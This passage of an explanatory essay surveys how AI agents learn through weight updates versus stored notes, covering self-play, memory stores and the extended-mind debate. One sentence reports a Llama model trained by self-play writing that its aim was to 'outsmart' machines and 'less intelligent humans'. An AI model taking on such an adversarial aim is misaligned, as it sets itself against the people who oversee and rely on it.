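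Predictions outperform separate tallies most clearly on unfamiliar goals. MAGELLAN's estimates for goals outside the training set were wrong by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 9 points for the expert-made groups. Separate tallies were wrong by 53 points because they start at zero for any new goal. The estimator worked poorly when the researchers froze its underlying language model.

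MAGELLAN's agent gets better at the goals it selects. Its prompt contains only the current scene and goal, so the improvement doesn't depend on a record of earlier episodes. The agent therefore learns in a lasting way that a frozen model does not. However, it has less freedom than LMA3 in what to attempt, because it selects from a fixed set of goals and the simulator judges success.

### HERAKLES: compiling a goal into a smaller network

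Goals become harder to learn as they require longer sequences of actions. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven et al., 2025) addresses this by dividing the work between two networks. Mistral 7B, a language model, chooses the next subgoal, and a network with only two million parameters carries it out. At first the small network can manage only single moves, so the language model has to choose each one. Once the small network can collect wood reliably, the language model can choose collecting wood as a single subgoal and plan how to use the wood.

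When the two networks reach a larger goal together, the system joins all the small network's moves into one sequence, labels it with the larger goal and trains the small network on it. The small network gradually learns to reach that goal alone, and the language model can then use it as a subgoal. Reinforcement learning also updates an adapter on the language model.

Another component estimates which subgoals the small network can reach from its current position. The language model mostly receives those subgoals, but each of the others has a small chance of being included. Otherwise, a low estimate could stop the agent from practising a goal, and the lack of practice would keep the estimate low. Agent 12 on the island was caught in the same loop when its notes included advice not to climb.

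Carta and colleagues tested the system in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 17 goals. The table shows success rates after 250,000 steps. One comparison agent was a trained language model that chose every move itself. The other, BOSS, used a frozen language model and a skill library that started from demonstrations.

| Goal | HERAKLES | Trained language model alone | BOSS, with a frozen language model |
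|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood (practised) | 92% | 80% | 88% |
| Collect four pieces of wood (new) | 91% | 7% | 55% |
| Make a wooden pickaxe (practised) | 47% | 75% | 37% |
| Make a wooden sword (new) | 40% | 0% | 33% |

The language model alone was the best at making a pickaxe, but it couldn't make a sword, a task that differs only in the last action. HERAKLES transferred much more of what it had learned. However, BOSS also made swords, and HERAKLES's sword results varied widely across its five runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. These results therefore support building on reusable skills more strongly than they support training the language model.

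HERAKLES uses MAGELLAN's method to choose which goals to practise, but the researchers supply the goals. Carta and colleagues suggest combining HERAKLES with a system that generates goals.

### Absolute Zero: one model sets the problems and solves them

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a language model write the problems it trained on. Each problem involves a short Python program, its input and its output. In one type, the model is given a program and an input and has to predict the output. For example, if the program reverses a list and drops the first item, the input 1, 2, 3 should give 2, 1. In another, the model has to find an input that produces a given output. In the third, it has to write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

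The same model acts as proposer and solver. As proposer, it looks at some of its earlier problems and writes a different one. Python runs the program, rejects it if it fails or gives inconsistent results, and otherwise supplies the correct answer. As solver, the model then attempts the problem several times and earns a reward for each correct answer. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

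reward = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the proposer earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Seven successes would earn it 0.125, and eight successes or none would earn it nothing. The familiar exercises that Nachkov and colleagues' agent kept choosing would earn the proposer almost nothing. Reinforcement learning uses both rewards to update the weights, so the model gets better at solving problems and more likely to write problems it can only sometimes solve.

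This reward measures how hard a problem is now, whereas DECSTR and MAGELLAN measure whether performance is changing. If the model writes a long scrambling calculation that always ends in 0 or 1, and can only guess the result, it will be right about half the time. The proposer will then keep receiving a reward of about 0.5 for such problems, even if practice never helps and learning progress stays close to zero.

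Practice on self-set problems still raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, from 40.2 to 50.4 on standard tests of coding and mathematics. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its practice problems were about code. The overall gain was larger for a model with 14 billion parameters (13.2 points) than for one with three billion (5.7 points).

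The best competing model of the same size scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems collected by people. But it started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. When Zhao and colleagues started from that version too, their method reached 46.8. In this comparison, training on self-set problems worked nearly as well as training on human-selected ones.

Training the proposer added only 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained by the full method. The general version scored 39.8 before any practice, and training the solver with an untrained proposer raised the score to 45.4. A model can apparently learn a lot from self-set problems before it has learned to set good ones. Showing the proposer its earlier problems mattered more than training it, since the score reached only 43.8 without them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that seeing earlier problems makes the new ones more diverse.

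R-Zero, a later system, trains separate copies of a model as proposer and solver, and rewards the proposer for problems that leave the solver uncertain. *SPADE* (2026) reports that R-Zero stopped improving after a few rounds, while PasoDoble, which bases its problems on knowledge from pretraining data, kept improving past that point. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls R-Zero's answers "pseudo-labels" because they stand in for answers known to be correct. Absolute Zero gets its answers from Python, so it may not plateau as R-Zero did. Still, the comparison with PasoDoble suggests that a model's own problems can run short of new material.

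Another open question is whether self-play teaches a model anything it couldn't already do. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) makes this its first research question about Absolute Zero. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in ten attempts to nine in ten, its test score rises a great deal, even though it could already solve the problem sometimes. The distinction between gaining a new ability and making an existing one reliable matters less for the mastery sense of "autotelic", because DECSTR also turns occasional successes into reliable ones when it practises a stack.

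### SEAL: the model writes its own lessons for an assigned test

A model can write its own training data without setting its own goals. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAL, which gives a model a passage and has it write a list of the passage's implications. SEAL fine-tunes the model on this list, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of list that led to good answers.

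Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without the passage. Fine-tuning on the passage alone made almost no difference (33.5%). Adding the model's own implications to the training data raised the score to 39.7%, and it rose to 47.0% after the model learned to write better ones. Implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3%.

The researchers chose the passages and questions, so SEAL's model decides how to study but not what to study. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model can write training data and choose some settings, but a fixed procedure updates the weights. SEAL therefore has lasting learning without self-set goals, whereas a frozen model can set its own goals but loses what it learned when it loses its context.

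| System | What practice changes | Where the goals come from | What judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMA3 | A dictionary of action sequences | ChatGPT invents them | ChatGPT |
| MAGELLAN | Adapters on the language model | The agent chooses from a fixed set | The simulator |
| HERAKLES | An adapter on the language model, and a small network | MAGELLAN's method chooses from 17 goals | The game |
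| Absolute Zero | The language model | The model invents problems of three types | Python |
| SEAL | The language model | The researchers assign them | Questions with known answers |

Absolute Zero comes closest to updating a model's weights through goals the model invents, but the researchers fixed the types of problem it could set and rewarded it for setting useful problems. Nothing in this design would lead the model to choose a goal such as arranging cubes into the shape of Orion.

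### What weight updates cost

An agent can use knowledge in its weights without searching for the right record. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), this knowledge may also generalise beyond the experience that produced it. Absolute Zero, for example, improved at mathematics after practising with code, whereas a note about one program's output would hardly have helped with an algebra problem.

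The most familiar drawback is forgetting. Many abilities depend on the same weights, so an update that improves one can damage another. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, its scores on questions about earlier passages fell gradually but didn't collapse. HERAKLES limits forgetting by regularly retraining its small network on old skills, which takes extra computing time. When an agent adds a note to a file instead, the old notes remain, though they may become harder to find.

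Updates are also slow. An agent can write a note in seconds, but fine-tuning and testing a model on a single SEAL list takes 30 to 45 seconds. The model learned to write better lists over two rounds, each with 50 passages and five lists per passage. Those 500 tests would take about four to six hours if run one after another, and they only improve how the model studies short passages.

Mistakes in the weights are hard to remove. Cloos and colleagues improved agent 7's towers by deleting a false belief from its notes. If training had spread the belief across millions of weights, they would have had no passage to delete. Engineers can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but then they lose everything the model has learned since. Training can also have side effects unrelated to the intended skill. A Llama model trained with Absolute Zero wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart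 all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

External records can also be hard to undo. If an agent has copied a false note into a summary, deleting the original leaves the copy in place. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving lasting information than on governing, recovering or removing it.

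### The same experience in weights and in records

In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) directly compared weights with external records. Gemma-4-31B, a language model that can read images, controlled a simulated robot arm that had to reach within five centimetres of a cube. The model wrote a short lesson after each attempt and received lessons and pictures from similar past scenes before each new one. Tu then used these memory-assisted attempts to train several adapters on the same base model. Some learned only the actions, while others also learned from text that included the lessons.

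Including the lessons and the model's reasoning in the training data raised success by only one percentage point over training on actions alone. Tu had announced the hypotheses and tests in advance, but the experiment was too small to reliably detect the smallest effect he was looking for, so the result doesn't show that the lessons had no effect on the weights.

Giving one of the trained models access to the stored lessons, without changing its weights, raised its success rate by 34 points, to about the level of the model that had produced the lessons. The original model with no adapter reached 48% with the same lessons, so training had no detectable benefit once the lessons were available. On a harder task, access to the lessons added only six points, which could have been chance.

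Tu suggests that the weights learned an average correction and the records supplied the right correction for each scene. As an invented example, suppose the arm overshoots nearby cubes by 6 centimetres and distant ones by 18. If training teaches it to aim 12 centimetres shorter every time, it will still miss every cube by 6 centimetres. With a record of a similar scene, it can use the right correction.

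Networks can learn different responses to different situations, as the small network in HERAKLES does. But HERAKLES practised for 250,000 steps and learned from its own successes and failures, whereas Tu's adapters learned from 2,791 stored decisions. Tu's experiment is best read as a warning about training on a modest number of records. Tu also cites a study of agents that operate computer screens, in which some kinds of experience were more useful when trained into the weights and others when placed in the context. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, too, weight updates added little to the gain from replaying earlier attempts.

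One practical response is to keep the records until tests show that the updated weights can replace them. *ENGRAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fine-tunes a model on stored experience, then compares the updated model without its records to the original model with them on each skill. Suppose the original succeeds in 70% of checks with its records, and the designers will accept a loss of five points. If the updated model reaches 68% alone, the system can remove that skill's records from the store it searches. If it reaches only 55%, the records stay. The updated model must also exceed a minimum score, so that two equally bad results don't count as a pass.

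In one comparison, an agent that removed records after this check performed almost as well as one that kept everything, and better than one that removed them immediately after training. Yang and colleagues found that the agent still needed the records for some skills after training. Researchers set the tasks, and a stronger model demonstrated skills that the agent couldn't yet perform. An agent practising its own projects would usually have neither assigned tasks nor a stronger model to learn from.

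### When the records train a successor

A deployed model's projects could also change weights much later, if a developer uses the transcripts to train its next model. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train new models on chats and coding sessions from consumer users who allowed it. The change did not apply to its commercial services. OpenAI's policy at that time allowed training on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. These policies concern users' data and don't establish whether transcripts of a model's self-set projects are ever used to train its successor.

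Even if it does, the successor may not learn anything from it. The transcript of the o3 agent's ant project would be a tiny part of the training data, and much of its mathematics would probably appear elsewhere. To measure the effect of such transcripts, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with them and one without, and compare the models on held-out goals. Tu's experiment is a small version of this delayed case, in which later adapters were trained on a model's stored attempts. Those adapters gained little from the lessons in the training data, although the same lessons were valuable as records.

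If the successor does improve, it may still be the same agent that did the project, since a change in the weights doesn't by itself make it a different one. Absolute Zero's weights change at every update, and people still naturally describe one model that practises and improves. Each version starts from the previous one, continues the same activity and sets new problems based on what it can now do.

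The delayed case can lack all of these connections. A developer may train the successor from scratch, with a different network and mostly unrelated data. The old model may still be running without having benefited from its project. A developer might also use one transcript to train five successors, and if these are distinct individuals, they can't all be the original agent. The successor then learns from the original agent's projects, much as an apprentice might learn from a dead craftsman's notebooks, but the original agent learns nothing from them.

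In an intermediate case, an engineer fine-tunes a single model every night on the projects it chose that day, and the model continues the next morning with the same files and the updated weights. This is more plausibly one continuing agent, because the delay is only a few hours and no rival copy exists. If the model then chose projects based on what it had learned from the previous night's training, it would complete the same loop as DECSTR, with longer pauses between practice and updates.

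One could also treat the whole series of models as the learner. A company's tenth model may be better at building simulated robots because earlier models tried it, and it may choose harder projects as a result. The series could then be autotelic in the mastery sense, even though no single deployed model was. But the models' own choices would have to guide what later models learn. If the developer selects the transcripts, decides what counts as success and assigns most of the training tasks, the developer is directing the learning, and the models' projects are only part of the training data.

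## If the skill is stored in a file, has the model learned?

Fine-tuning a model every night changes its weights. If the harness only saves the model's notes to a file, the weights stay the same, yet the next day's work may improve just as much. Whether anything has learned then depends on whether the file counts as part of the agent. If it does, the agent has changed; otherwise, a fixed model is acting in a changed environment.

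### Two descriptions of one run

Suppose the block-stacking model from the earlier example saves a note before the reset, reminding itself to check the coordinates before letting go. In the next session the harness adds the note to the opening prompt, and the model succeeds six times in ten from the start instead of once. With θ for the weights, p for the prompt and M for the saved file, the probability of an action a is

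π_θ(a | p, M)

Someone who takes the agent to be the model alone will call π_θ the policy and treat M as part of what the model observes, like the positions of the blocks. That policy was the same in both sessions. Someone who takes the agent to be the model and its file together will define the policy as

Π_M(a | p) = π_θ(a | p, M)

and this policy changed when M did. Both descriptions give every action the same probability, so nothing in the run can show that one of them is wrong.

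Some boundaries are still more sensible than others. If the model had left two blocks stacked on the table overnight, it would finish a three-block tower sooner in the morning. Nobody would say it had got better at stacking, because the advantage would disappear as soon as someone cleared the table. The note, however, would help with other blocks on other tables. Cloos and colleagues drew the same boundary on their island, where the software put the blocks back every hour but kept the files.

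An environment can also do the work of memory without anyone counting it as part of the agent. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent saw some particular other thing earlier. For example, a reader who finds the corner of a page folded can be sure that she once saw it unfolded. They prove that one can shorten any history H that contains an artifact by at least one observation, giving H′, and lose nothing that helps to predict the next observation O:

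I(O ; H) = I(O ; H′)

Small learning programs then searched for a goal on a grid of 169 squares. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action and the shortest path marked on the floor earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no marked path. In some conditions, leaving a fading trail also let a program match a larger one that left none.

Notes can replace internal memory in much the same way, except that a note guarantees nothing, as agent 12's false belief about jumping showed.

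### Learning at a simulated bank

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much a frozen model improves when only its memory store changes. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, but they have released their data and code.

One agent worked for a simulated bank. In each of 97 tasks, a second language model played a customer, and the agent succeeded if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. The bank's rules were spread over about 700 documents, which the agent could search whether or not it had a memory. It attempted all 97 tasks once, then went through them three more times.

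After each conversation, the agent wrote short rules to its store, each describing a situation and what to do in it. In one version of the experiment, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could record only what to avoid. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after every failure.

Mistral Large, an open-weight model, succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts without a memory, 10.3% with the one-bit verdict and 17.0% with corrections. The success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. The improvement appeared only as the memory filled. In the first round, Mistral solved six tasks without a memory, five with verdicts and nine with corrections. By the fourth round, it solved 14 with verdicts and 23 with corrections, while the agent without a memory had not improved.

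One objection is that the store just held the answers to the tasks. The agent met the same tasks four times, and after a failure it had to copy the decisive actions into its rule word for word. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time, so the agent had to recognise when a rule applied. They also point out that a different model could use the rules, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a different model could use stored answers too.

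Tablan and colleagues' data suggest the learning was narrow. Late in the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet success in that round was about the same as without a memory. They think this is because each task depended on its own rule. They didn't test new types of task.

Even so, a bank clerk who gets a request wrong, reads the correction and handles the next such request properly has learned something. If the store is part of the agent, the agent has learned too. The benchmark set every task and supplied all the feedback, so the agent's own goals played no part. The experiment therefore shows that a frozen-weight agent can learn something lasting without setting its own goals. An agent with its own projects, however, would seldom have anyone to give it the correct answer.

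### Notes written by another model

An engineer can copy a skill stored in a file to a model that never practised it. Tablan and colleagues froze the stores that Mistral and Sonnet had built from corrections and let each model read the other's. Mistral's success rate rose from 0.064 to 0.289, and Sonnet's rose from 0.248 to 0.314.

The gains differ mainly because Sonnet had solved more of the tasks that Mistral couldn't. While building its store, Sonnet solved 49 tasks that Mistral never solved alone, and the reverse was true of only seven. On those tasks, each model succeeded in about 31% of attempts when using the other's store.

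Lessons written by one model can also make another model perform worse. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models extract lessons from their own solutions to mathematics and programming problems, then gave the lessons to other models. Qwen2.5-7B solved fewer problems with lessons from the larger Qwen2.5-32B than with no lessons.

| Model and test | No memory | Its own notes | Another model's notes |
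|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, banking | 6.4% | 17.0% | 28.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) |
| Claude Sonnet 5, banking | 24.8% | 39.7% | 31.4% (Mistral Large) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 52.2% | 60.0% | 50.6% (Qwen2.5-32B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming (HumanEval) | 42.7% | 42.7% | 34.1% (Qwen2.5-32B) |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics (MATH500) | 27.4% | 29.2% | 18.8% (Qwen2.5-32B) |
| Llama-3-8B, programming (HumanEval) | 29.3% | 42.7% | 34.1% (Qwen2.5-32B) |

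The banking figures for a model's own notes include the early rounds, when the store was nearly empty, but the borrowed stores were full from the start. Mistral still solved more tasks with Sonnet's store than the 24% it solved in its own best round.

Chang and colleagues think notes mix knowledge of the task with the habits of the model that wrote them. A method that suits a large model may be too difficult for a small one. They got better results by comparing different models' attempts at the same problem and keeping only what distinguished the successful attempts from the failed ones. This raised Qwen2.5-7B to 67.0% on the mathematics test. The bank's rules may have transferred better because they recorded which action the bank required, which is the same whichever model reads the rules.

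How much stored notes help also depends on how well the model that wrote them takes notes. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models take notes on 48 invented histories, then answer questions from their own notes and from each other's. Llama-3.1-8B answered 9.9 percentage points more questions correctly from Qwen's notes than from its own, while Qwen2.5-7B did 13.3 points worse with Llama's notes than with its own. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 86% of the necessary evidence and Llama's only 65%. When both models instead filled in a form with the same fixed fields, which model had filled it in made almost no difference.

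*WikiSkill* (2026) reports that skills developed from the experience of Qwen-3.5-4B lowered that model's own score on a set of questions called OfficeQA from 30.2% to 28.5%. The same skills raised the score of a larger model, Qwen-3.6-27B, from 42.1% to 52.9%.

These results make it hard to attribute the skill to the file alone, because the same file can help one model and hinder another, or to the model alone, because its weights never changed. The improvement depends on the combination of the two. Mistral never practised what it could do with Sonnet's store, so the improvement also need not come from the model's own experience, which matters for the mastery sense of "autotelic".

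### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), a philosophy paper about minds and external records, compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in the notebook and goes there too.

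We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opens his notebook, because the notebook guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. They think it is only a shallow difference that his information lies outside his skin. On this view, Otto himself is a system made up of a person and a notebook.

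"The Extended Mind" adds a twin who is physically identical to Otto but whose notebook has the wrong address for the museum, so he walks to 51st Street. Since the two men's bodies are identical, the difference in their beliefs must lie in the notebooks.

Something close to this thought experiment happened on the island. The agents had identical weights, but agent 1's notes were right about how far a jump lifts the body and agent 12's were wrong. One of them climbed and the other never tried. Their files were the only lasting difference between them, so we can say they had different beliefs about jumping at the start of a session only if we count the files as part of the agents.

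Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to everything a person can look up. They describe four features that make Otto's case clear, though they consider the fourth debatable. An agent's notes can be checked against each feature.

**When the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.** The island harness put the whole file of techniques into every new context, so the agents could hardly avoid it. The bank agent had to decide to search its store and got one reminder per conversation. Some of the self-written skills in *SkillsBench* don't meet this condition because the agents showed no sign of having opened them.

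**The information is easy to get at.** The island agents' techniques also meet this condition, but a large store may not. When Goyal and Ray kept transcripts in a searchable store, the search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time, as if Otto failed to find the right page two times out of five.

**Otto accepts what he reads without question.** Agent 12 did the same, and its performance suffered. Lee and colleagues improved their agent's results by encouraging it to check doubtful lessons against the original record. An agent that questions its notes more may therefore perform better but meet this condition less well.

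**Otto consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.** Nobody knows whether a language model consciously accepts anything. If recording the information as true is enough, the island agents' own notes meet this condition, but Sonnet's store does not meet it for Mistral, because Mistral had no part in writing it.

Belief may not require the fourth condition, since a person could perhaps acquire a belief by having their memory tampered with. The condition matters more for learning, which depends on where an improvement came from. If a surgeon could implant a memory of the museum's address, the patient might believe the address was correct but wouldn't have learned it by visiting the museum. Similarly, an agent can have a skill because of a borrowed file, but it has learned the skill from its own projects only if the file records what happened in them.

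### Does using a notebook make it part of you?

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject Clark and Chalmers' conclusion. They joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that two things can affect each other closely without one being part of the other. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but isn't part of the muscle. They call ignoring this distinction the coupling-constitution fallacy.

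Given this objection, deletion experiments can show that an agent depends on a note, but not that the note is part of the agent. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external part of a coupled system reduces its competence, much as removing part of a brain would. The island agent did build fewer towers after losing its passages on making cubes. But a carpenter also builds less without a hammer, even though the hammer isn't part of the carpenter.

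In a reply to Adams and Aizawa, Clark agrees that a pencil doesn't think, but points out that a single neuron doesn't think either. He asks instead whether something is part of a larger system that thinks. Because close use isn't enough to make it part of one, he and Chalmers set conditions on how reliably a person can access a record and how much they trust it.

In *The bounds of cognition*, Adams and Aizawa (2001) propose two requirements for a process to count as cognitive. It must involve content that, unlike written words, doesn't get its meaning from convention. It must also use the right kind of mechanism, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Otto's notebook fails both requirements, since its words have meaning only by convention and Otto has to find the page and read it, which Inga doesn't have to do. Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could in principle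 extend beyond the brain but hold that no actual human mind does.

Their first requirement doesn't clearly separate a model from its notes, because philosophers dispute whether anything inside a language model has meaning of its own. If nothing does, the model fails the requirement with or without a file.

The second requirement is more useful here. A model has to read a note, but it can use what training left in its weights without reading it. However, it also has to read its own attempts from ten minutes ago, which are text in its context just as the note is. The difference between Inga and Otto is therefore more like the difference between weights and context than the one between context and file. Someone who accepts that the block-stacker learned within its first session can't reject learning through notes merely because the model has to read them.

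We can also decide what learned without deciding what has a mind. Adams and Aizawa could agree that Otto finds more museums as his notebook fills up, while denying that the notebook thinks. The bank agent, taken as a whole deployed system, got better at its tasks and kept the improvement, but the language model inside it did not change. Even on Clark and Chalmers' view, the model hasn't learned, because they would credit the learning to the whole system. Someone who uses "agent" for the whole system, as Cloos and colleagues do, can say the agent has learned.

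### A skill without a record, and a record without a skill

Amnesia research gives a reason to distinguish a record from a trained ability. Henry Molaison, who had lost parts of both temporal lobes to epilepsy surgery, got better with practice at tracing a star in a mirror but did not remember practicing.

A frozen model with notes is in roughly the opposite position to Molaison, who improved with practice he couldn't remember. The model can read that it practised yesterday and what it found, but the practice hasn't changed the network that will choose its next action. Molaison's improvement didn't depend on a written record, whereas the model loses its gains if someone takes the file away.

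Without notes, the model retains less than Molaison did, because it keeps neither the record nor the skill. A closer human match may be the patient described in *Amnesia Associated with Bilateral Hippocampal and Bilateral Basal Ganglia Lesions in Anoxia*, who had damage to both the hippocampus, which the brain needs for remembering events, and the basal ganglia, which contribute to learning skills. He improved at a timed drawing test but kept less of the improvement after a delay than a patient with Alzheimer's disease did. Otto, who also has Alzheimer's, might therefore retain some skills that he never wrote down.

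The contrast between Molaison and the model is less sharp than it looks, because he too had something like a prompt. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that he received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task. He needed those facts to begin, so his case doesn't show a skill working without knowledge. But the instructions were the same each day, so his improvement must have come from a change in him.

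Written advice is a poor substitute for practice in people. Someone who reads that a mirror reverses the pencil's movement will still draw a crooked star when tracing one in a mirror. But a language model that controls its body through typed commands can sometimes apply advice immediately. Agent 1's notes on throwing helped it improve as much as a person might after days of practice.

A file can also contain more than advice. The code that Claude Opus 5 stored in *SEAR* could control a robot with no language model running, so it worked more like a trained reflex than a diary entry, even though it was outside the network. Unlike Molaison's skill with the mirror, the code could also be copied to another robot in seconds.
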